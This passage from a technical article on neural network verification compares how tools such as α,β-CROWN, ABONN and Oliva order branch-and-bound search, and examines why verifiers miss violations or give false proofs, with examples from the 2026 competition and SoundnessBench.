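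Random inputs work much less well when the network has many inputs. In the 2026 competition, NNV started with a fixed number of sample inputs, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, started with PGD. They found the following numbers of violations:

| Benchmark | Inputs | NNV | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 645 | 662 | 662 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 12 | 33 | 33 |
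| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 10 | 35 | 38 |

On networks with 30 inputs, NNV found 97% as many violations as SuperSimple, but on the image networks it found only 36% and 29% as many. These figures may overstate how well sampling works, because NNV's later exact analysis can also find violations.

α,β-CROWN can run a gradient attack before it splits. For the proof, it starts with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, then uses branch and bound with β multipliers and cuts. On smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed integer solver, with α-CROWN supplying the ranges of the neurons.

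The time limit determines how much of this a tool can do. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the limit for each problem. The rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this. The 3,373 problems on the regular track had an average limit of about 141 seconds. It was 20 seconds for sentence classification and 20 minutes for VGGNet16, a large image network. Oliva and ABONN had 1,000 seconds per problem in their tests, far more than the regular track's average.

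### What an attack leaves for branch and bound

On the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. Violations made up 37% of its results, down from 42% in 2025, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had a similar mix, with 1,161 violations and 1,947 proofs.

These totals don't show which stage settled each problem, but SuperSimple gives a good estimate of how many the early stages can settle, because it has only those stages. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them succeeds. It found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties.

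SuperSimple returned results on only 16 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and proved 1,607 properties. SuperSimple found 93% as many violations but proved only 34% as many properties. Without the safe sentence classification benchmark, which accounts for 662 of the violations, SuperSimple found 81% as many violations as α,β-CROWN.

The lead of 80 violations came from six benchmarks:

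| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 0 | 45 |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks (SAT ReLU) | 34 | 50 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 38 | 47 |
| Power grid control (ML4ACOPF) | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 38 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 126 | 127 |

More than half of the lead came from a benchmark built to defeat attacks. The benchmark of certifiably trained networks was instead designed to be hard for complete verifiers, and it included problems on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 violations on this benchmark, so branch and bound added 27 proofs and apparently no violations.

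On the 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 1,143 more problems than SuperSimple, and only 7% of these were violations. A guided search order faces this mix when easy attacks and easy proofs are tried first. With this mix, a fivefold speedup on false properties would cut the mean time in the earlier mixed-workload example by only about 3%.

The true share could be somewhat different. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, possibly for lack of time, so a faster version might leave fewer true properties for the search. Some of the 80 extra violations may have come from a better attack in α,β-CROWN rather than from branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also left about 200 problems unsettled, and some of these may have violations that a guided search order could find.

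One competitor lets guided search be compared with a plain attack, though only roughly. ACT, whose team includes two of ABONN's developers, draws on ABONN's tree search, among other methods. It found 759 violations, fewer than SuperSimple, but the difference varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | ACT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 46 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 34 |
| Sentence classification | 585 | 662 |
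| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 33 |
| CORA | 4 | 126 |

ACT did better on collision avoidance and logic puzzles, where PGD missed many violations, and worse on images and sentences, where PGD found nearly all of them. The tools differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the search order, but the pattern suggests that a verifier needs both methods.

Tests of Oliva and ABONN suggest a larger role for guided search, but they do not show how many of the extra violations a gradient attack would have found.

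### Running the attack and the proof together

An attack that fails delays the proof. Suppose a failed attack takes A seconds and a proof takes P seconds when each has the whole GPU. If the attack runs first, proving a true property takes A + P seconds. If the two share the GPU equally, the proof finishes after 2P seconds when P is at most A. When P is larger, it finishes after A + P seconds, because the proof has the whole GPU once the attack is over. Sharing is therefore never slower than running the attack first when the property is true, but it doubles the time the attack needs to find a violation when the property is false.

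A verifier can also run the approximate proof first and attack only if that fails. The table assumes that a failed attack takes 10 seconds, a successful one takes 1 second, and the approximate verifier takes 2 seconds:

| Property | Attack first | Shared GPU | Approximate proof first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the approximate verifier proves it | 12 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| False, and the attack finds a violation | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |

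If 37% of the properties are false, the average time is 7.9 seconds with the attack first, 3.3 with a shared GPU and 2.4 with the approximate proof first. Running the attack first is fastest only when more than 80 to 90% of properties are false. For a true property that needs 300 seconds of branch and bound, the order of the early stages hardly matters. Starting with the approximate verifier also lets the attack begin from x̂, an advantage not included in these figures.

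Running an attack and a proof in parallel is most attractive when they use different hardware, because neither slows the other. BaB-Attack computes bounds on the GPU, runs exact solvers on the CPU, and passes promising inputs and sub-problems between them. In the 2026 competition, a new tool called Agate ran an attack and a proof in parallel, mostly on a single GPU. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so its results don't show whether the arrangement worked.

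## How a violation can still be missed

In theory, a guided search on a ReLU network finds a violation whenever one exists, but it can run out of time first. A software fault or rounding error can also make it report a false property as proved.

### Why the guarantee survives a change of order

An input belongs to a sub-problem if it lies in the original region and gives every split neuron the sign that the sub-problem requires. The proof has four steps:

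1. The sub-problems cover the region. Every input makes the next split neuron either active or inactive, so it belongs to one of the two halves. At any time, each input in the original region therefore belongs to an open sub-problem or a proved one.
2. The search closes a sub-problem only when p̂ is positive. Since p̂ is never above the real margin, a closed sub-problem contains no violation.
3. The tree is finite. With n unstable neurons, no path has more than n splits, so the tree has at most 2^(n+1) − 1 sub-problems. Each round splits one of them, so the search ends after at most 2^n − 1 rounds.
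4. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the margin is a linear function and the constraints are linear too. A linear program then either proves the sub-problem or returns a real counterexample.

None of these steps involves the order in which the search visits subproblems. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for plain branch and bound and omit the details for Oliva because it changes only that order.

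A guided search adds only one new element, the value R that it passes up the tree. R for the original problem must become −∞ only when every open sub-problem is proved. Taking the higher value of the two halves ensures this, provided the values are current. As printed, ABONN's algorithm passes up the potentiality each half had when it was first scored, so a violation two levels down would never reach the top. This is probably a misprint, since Fukuda and colleagues' own example ends with a violation at that depth.

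### What the proof requires of a program

The first step fails if the program computes a neuron's range incorrectly. Suppose the true range is −0.1 to 3 but the program computes 0.1 to 3. It then treats the neuron as always active and uses the wrong formula for every input that makes it inactive.

The second step fails if the program closes a sub-problem with a score of exactly zero. The plain algorithm in the Oliva paper does this, because it checks the suspect input and splits only if p̂ is below zero. If the margin in the two-neuron example starts from 3.25 instead of 3, the margin at (1, 1) is exactly 0, which violates the property. When the search splits on the sign of x1 − x2 and then splits the positive half on the sign of x1 + x2, the three remaining sub-problems score 0, 0 and 0.5. The algorithm as printed then reports the property as proved, even though the verifier returned (1,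 1) as the suspect input. Treating a score of zero as undecided fixes this.

The fourth step needs a linear program that includes all the sign constraints. Bound propagation alone can leave a fully split sub-problem undecided, as the one-neuron network showed. Neither the plain algorithm nor Oliva's has a step for this case, so both would call the branching rule with no neuron left to split.

A verifier therefore needs an exact check at fully split sub-problems. If the linear program has no solution, the sub-problem is empty and the search can close it. If the minimum is positive, the sub-problem is proved. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input at the minimum is a real counterexample. If the solver stops for any other reason, such as numerical trouble, the sub-problem must stay open and the final answer can't be "proved".

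### Running out of time in the wrong branch

Both ABONN and Oliva return "timeout" if R for the original problem is still finite when the time runs out. A violation may still exist in that case. We can't infer that one is unlikely, even though a guided search looks in the most suspicious places first, because the ranking isn't a probability and nobody has calibrated it against real violations.

A timeout is little evidence that a network has no violation. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with known violations that strong attacks cannot find. They ran seven configurations of four verifiers on these networks for up to 100 seconds per problem. The networks with two convolutional layers had 34 such violations. No configuration found any of them or claimed a proof, so every run on these problems ended without an answer.

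A misleading score can also cause the search to miss a violation, even when the time limit is generous. Problem 28 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues is a likely example. Repeated runs of annealed Oliva solved it, but ABONN did not, even with extra time.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because ABONN would have found the violation eventually. The paper doesn't explain the failure, but ABONN's exploration bonus suggests a possible cause. The bonus depends on the logarithm of the size of the tree, so a neglected branch grows very slowly. Suppose one half leads the other by 0.1 in R and the lead never changes. With ABONN's default settings, the trailing half gets this many sub-problems:

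| Sub-problems in both halves | Sub-problems in the trailing half |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 62 |
| 100,000 | 87 |

If the violation in the trailing half takes 200 sub-problems to reach, ABONN won't find it in any practical amount of time. With the same lead, annealed Oliva enters the trailing half in about 90 of its first 500 rounds and adds about 180 sub-problems there. Every new run explores that half again.

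In a real search, the lead changes as the scores rise, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Problem 28 is a single case, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. The comparison also leaves out any problem whose violation every tool missed.

### Dropping low-ranked sub-problems

A search can save time and memory by deleting low-ranked sub-problems. Beam search, for example, might keep only the 100 highest-ranked sub-problems at each depth. This breaks the second step of the proof, because the search discards sub-problems that have no positive bound. The search then works only as an attack, which can find a real counterexample but can't prove that none exists, even when its list of sub-problems is empty.

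Even with a good ranking, the search misses many violations this way. If the sub-problem containing the violation has a 90% chance of surviving the cut at each depth, its chance of surviving 12 cuts is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier drops sub-problems and still claims a proof. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to delete a random share of the new sub-problems after each split, then ran both on four networks with 36 hidden violations in total. Depending on the network and tool, false proofs first appeared at deletion rates of 38% to 45%, and the tools claimed to prove every false property at 40% to 46%.

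The threshold is sharp probably because each split creates two sub-problems, so deleting half of them leaves one on average and the list stops growing. The threshold is a little below half because the verifier also closes some sub-problems legitimately. With fewer deletions, the list keeps growing until the time limit and the fault goes undetected. A verifier that wrongly deleted 30% of its sub-problems would have passed this test, yet it could give false proofs on easier problems.

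A program that prunes low-ranked sub-problems can keep the search complete by moving them to a second list and returning to them when the first is empty. If it deletes them instead, it must record that it did so and answer "unknown" when it finds no violation.

### Trees that never end

The third step of the proof relies on each neuron needing only one split, which isn't true of every search. A verifier that splits the input region can halve a range repeatedly. If the activation function is smooth, like the sigmoid, a verifier can split a neuron's input range at any point, but the function is still curved on both sides of the split. In both cases the tree may be infinite, and a search that always follows the ranking can neglect a branch forever.

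The depth term in counterexample potentiality, λ·d/K, makes this worse. It can't exceed λ when the search splits only ReLU neurons, because d can't exceed K, but d has no limit when the search splits inputs. Suppose K = 512, λ = 0.5, and an open sub-problem at depth 1 contains a violation. Its potentiality is at most 0.5 + 0.5/512, or about 0.501. Suppose also that every split in another branch leaves one half that the verifier can neither prove nor refute. From depth 514 onwards, the depth term alone gives that half a higher potentiality than the sub-problem with the violation, so a greedy search never returns to that sub-problem.

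ABONN and Oliva avoid this problem because they split only ReLU neurons. Adapting their ranking to other kinds of splits requires a fairness condition, which is that the search must choose every open sub-problem after a finite number of rounds. A simple way to ensure this is to take the oldest open sub-problem in every tenth round and follow the ranking in the other nine. The search then reaches a sub-problem with q older ones ahead of it within 10·(q + 1) rounds.

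ABONN's bonus would also make the search fair if the ranking had an upper limit, for instance if the depth term were capped. A neglected half's bonus grows without limit as the rest of the tree grows, though slowly, as the table above shows. Annealed Oliva would not be fair, because its temperature falls so fast that it is expected to choose a half trailing by 0.1 only about 90 times in an endless run. A minimum temperature would fix this, because the weaker half would always have some chance of being chosen.

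Fairness alone doesn't guarantee that the search finds a violation. A search that splits inputs must also keep halving the range of every input dimension, so that the boxes shrink in all directions, and the verifier must return inputs inside the box. If some input has a negative margin, all inputs close enough to it do too, because the network is continuous. Under these conditions, a fair search eventually reaches a box made up entirely of such inputs, and any input the verifier returns from that box is a real counterexample.

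The search can prove a true property without a fair order if the property's lowest margin is above zero and the bounds approach the real margin as boxes shrink. Every small enough box then scores above zero, so the tree is finite and the search finishes in any order. If the lowest margin is exactly zero, the scores may approach zero from below without reaching it, and even a fair search may never end.

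On a computer, halving a range stops when its ends are neighbouring floating-point numbers, so the search tree is finite. But it is far too large to search completely, so the user sees an ordinary timeout.

### Wrong proofs from software faults

Unlike a timeout, a wrong "proved" verdict leaves the user unaware that the question is still open. It is also hard to detect, because a property that no tool can refute may be true.

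Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test for such verdicts. For half of the problems, they chose a counterexample at random near the edge of the input region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the violations that survived AutoAttack and a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, which left 206 hidden violations in 26 networks. The other half have no planted violation, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

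The violating areas are tiny. On two of the networks, the planted counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from an input that the network classifies correctly, while the regions extended 0.5 and 0.2 from the original input.

Three of the four tools claimed false proofs. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
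| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The last two did not support the vision transformers, so their clean results cover fewer networks.

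α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it silently returned wrong bounds. The developers have since fixed the fault. Comparing the two tools with each other would not have exposed it, because they agreed on the wrong answer. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

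Search order can neither cause nor fix this kind of fault. A wrong bound changes which sub-problems the search creates, but the set is the same for every order. Whatever the order, a search that runs to the end will find a real counterexample if any sub-problem returns one, and will otherwise end with the same false proof. A branching rule can change the outcome because it creates different sub-problems, as the different counts for splitting neurons and inputs show. A programming error in the guidance code, such as losing a sub-problem while sorting the list, could also produce a false proof, but the ranking would not be the cause.

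SoundnessBench mostly detects large faults. Zhou and colleagues had to deliberately shrink the input region and the neuron ranges by 26% to 50% before either tool gave a false proof. A wrong verdict appears only if the faulty verifier finishes within the time limit, so a small error in the bounds can easily go unnoticed.

### Wrong answers in the competition

The annual competition added a version of SoundnessBench in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues note that every property in it was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, NeuralSAT received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, received one.

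Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the 2026 regular track. Agate had 955 of them because its counterexample files were faulty, NeuralSAT had 94, and nnenum had 58. The count includes reported violations without a valid counterexample, so it doesn't show how many proofs were wrong. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, and without its penalties NeuralSAT would have come third instead of fourth.

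The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unpenalised unless another tool finds the violation. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and claims a proof if none of the outputs it has computed violates the property. These claims are unsound according to its own description, yet it received credit for 204 of them. On one image generation benchmark, it received credit for nine proofs, more than any other tool.

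In 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, but these later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. No tool found a violation. ACT's results may be correct, but the competition's rules provide no way to confirm them.

ACT includes one safeguard that takes little compute. It runs the real network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds the verifier has computed. A single value outside the bounds proves they are wrong, and this check works even when the property is true.

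### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so even a correct program can compute a slightly wrong bound. If the true bound is −0.0000001 and the computed one is 0.0000001, the search closes a sub-problem that may contain a violation. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it does this when it runs on a CPU, but they don't make the same claim for GPUs. Another option is to close a sub-problem only if its score exceeds the largest possible rounding error, which requires more splits.

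An exact proof can also be wrong about the program that a user actually runs. Consider a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.25.

In exact arithmetic, the margin equals x − 0.25, which is at least 0.25, so the property is true. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart. The computer therefore rounds x + 16,777,216 to 16,777,216 and gets a margin of −0.25 for every input. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme weights, but smaller errors of the same kind matter when a margin is close to zero. The result can also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

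The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, which could make a true property count as false. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules in 2026. The input must now meet the specification exactly. If the output misses it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

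Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. This seems to have happened on a set of 50 cruise control problems in the extended track. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 violations, and neither received a penalty. Since 34 + 17 is more than 50, the two verifiers must have disagreed on at least one problem.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. A "proved" verdict can be checked too if the verifier outputs a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can confirm.

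For branch and bound, a certificate can consist of the splits and a short calculation for each closed sub-problem. Take the two-neuron example with a margin that starts from 4.5, where a single split on x1 + x2 was enough for a proof. The certificate would contain these two linear bounds:

| Sub-problem | Linear bound | Lowest value over the square |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 3.5 − 0.5·x1 + 1.25·x2 | 3.5 − 0.5 − 1.25 = 1.75 |
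| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3.5 − 2.5·x1 − 0.75·x2 | 3.5 − 2.5 − 0.75 = 0.25 |

The checker confirms that the two sub-problems cover the square, that each bound follows from the network and the relaxation, and that both lowest values are positive. It can use exact fractions, so rounding errors during the search don't matter. It also detects missing sub-problems, including any that the search deleted. The certificate doesn't record the order of the search, so guided search needs no special checker.

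In deeper networks, the certificate must also justify the ranges of neurons in later layers, because a neuron's upper line is valid only if its range is correct. Certificates for long searches can become very large, because each closed sub-problem may need a number for every neuron.

Zhou and colleagues point out that existing verifiers with certificates are tied to particular base verifiers and can't test other tools, whereas a benchmark can test any verifier. But a benchmark can expose faults only on its own problems, while a certificate covers the property the user cares about. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

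A checker must read the network file independently. If it handled average pooling with the same mistake as the verifier, it would approve the same false proofs. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would also approve the network with the weight of 16,777,216, which fails on every input when it runs in 32-bit arithmetic.
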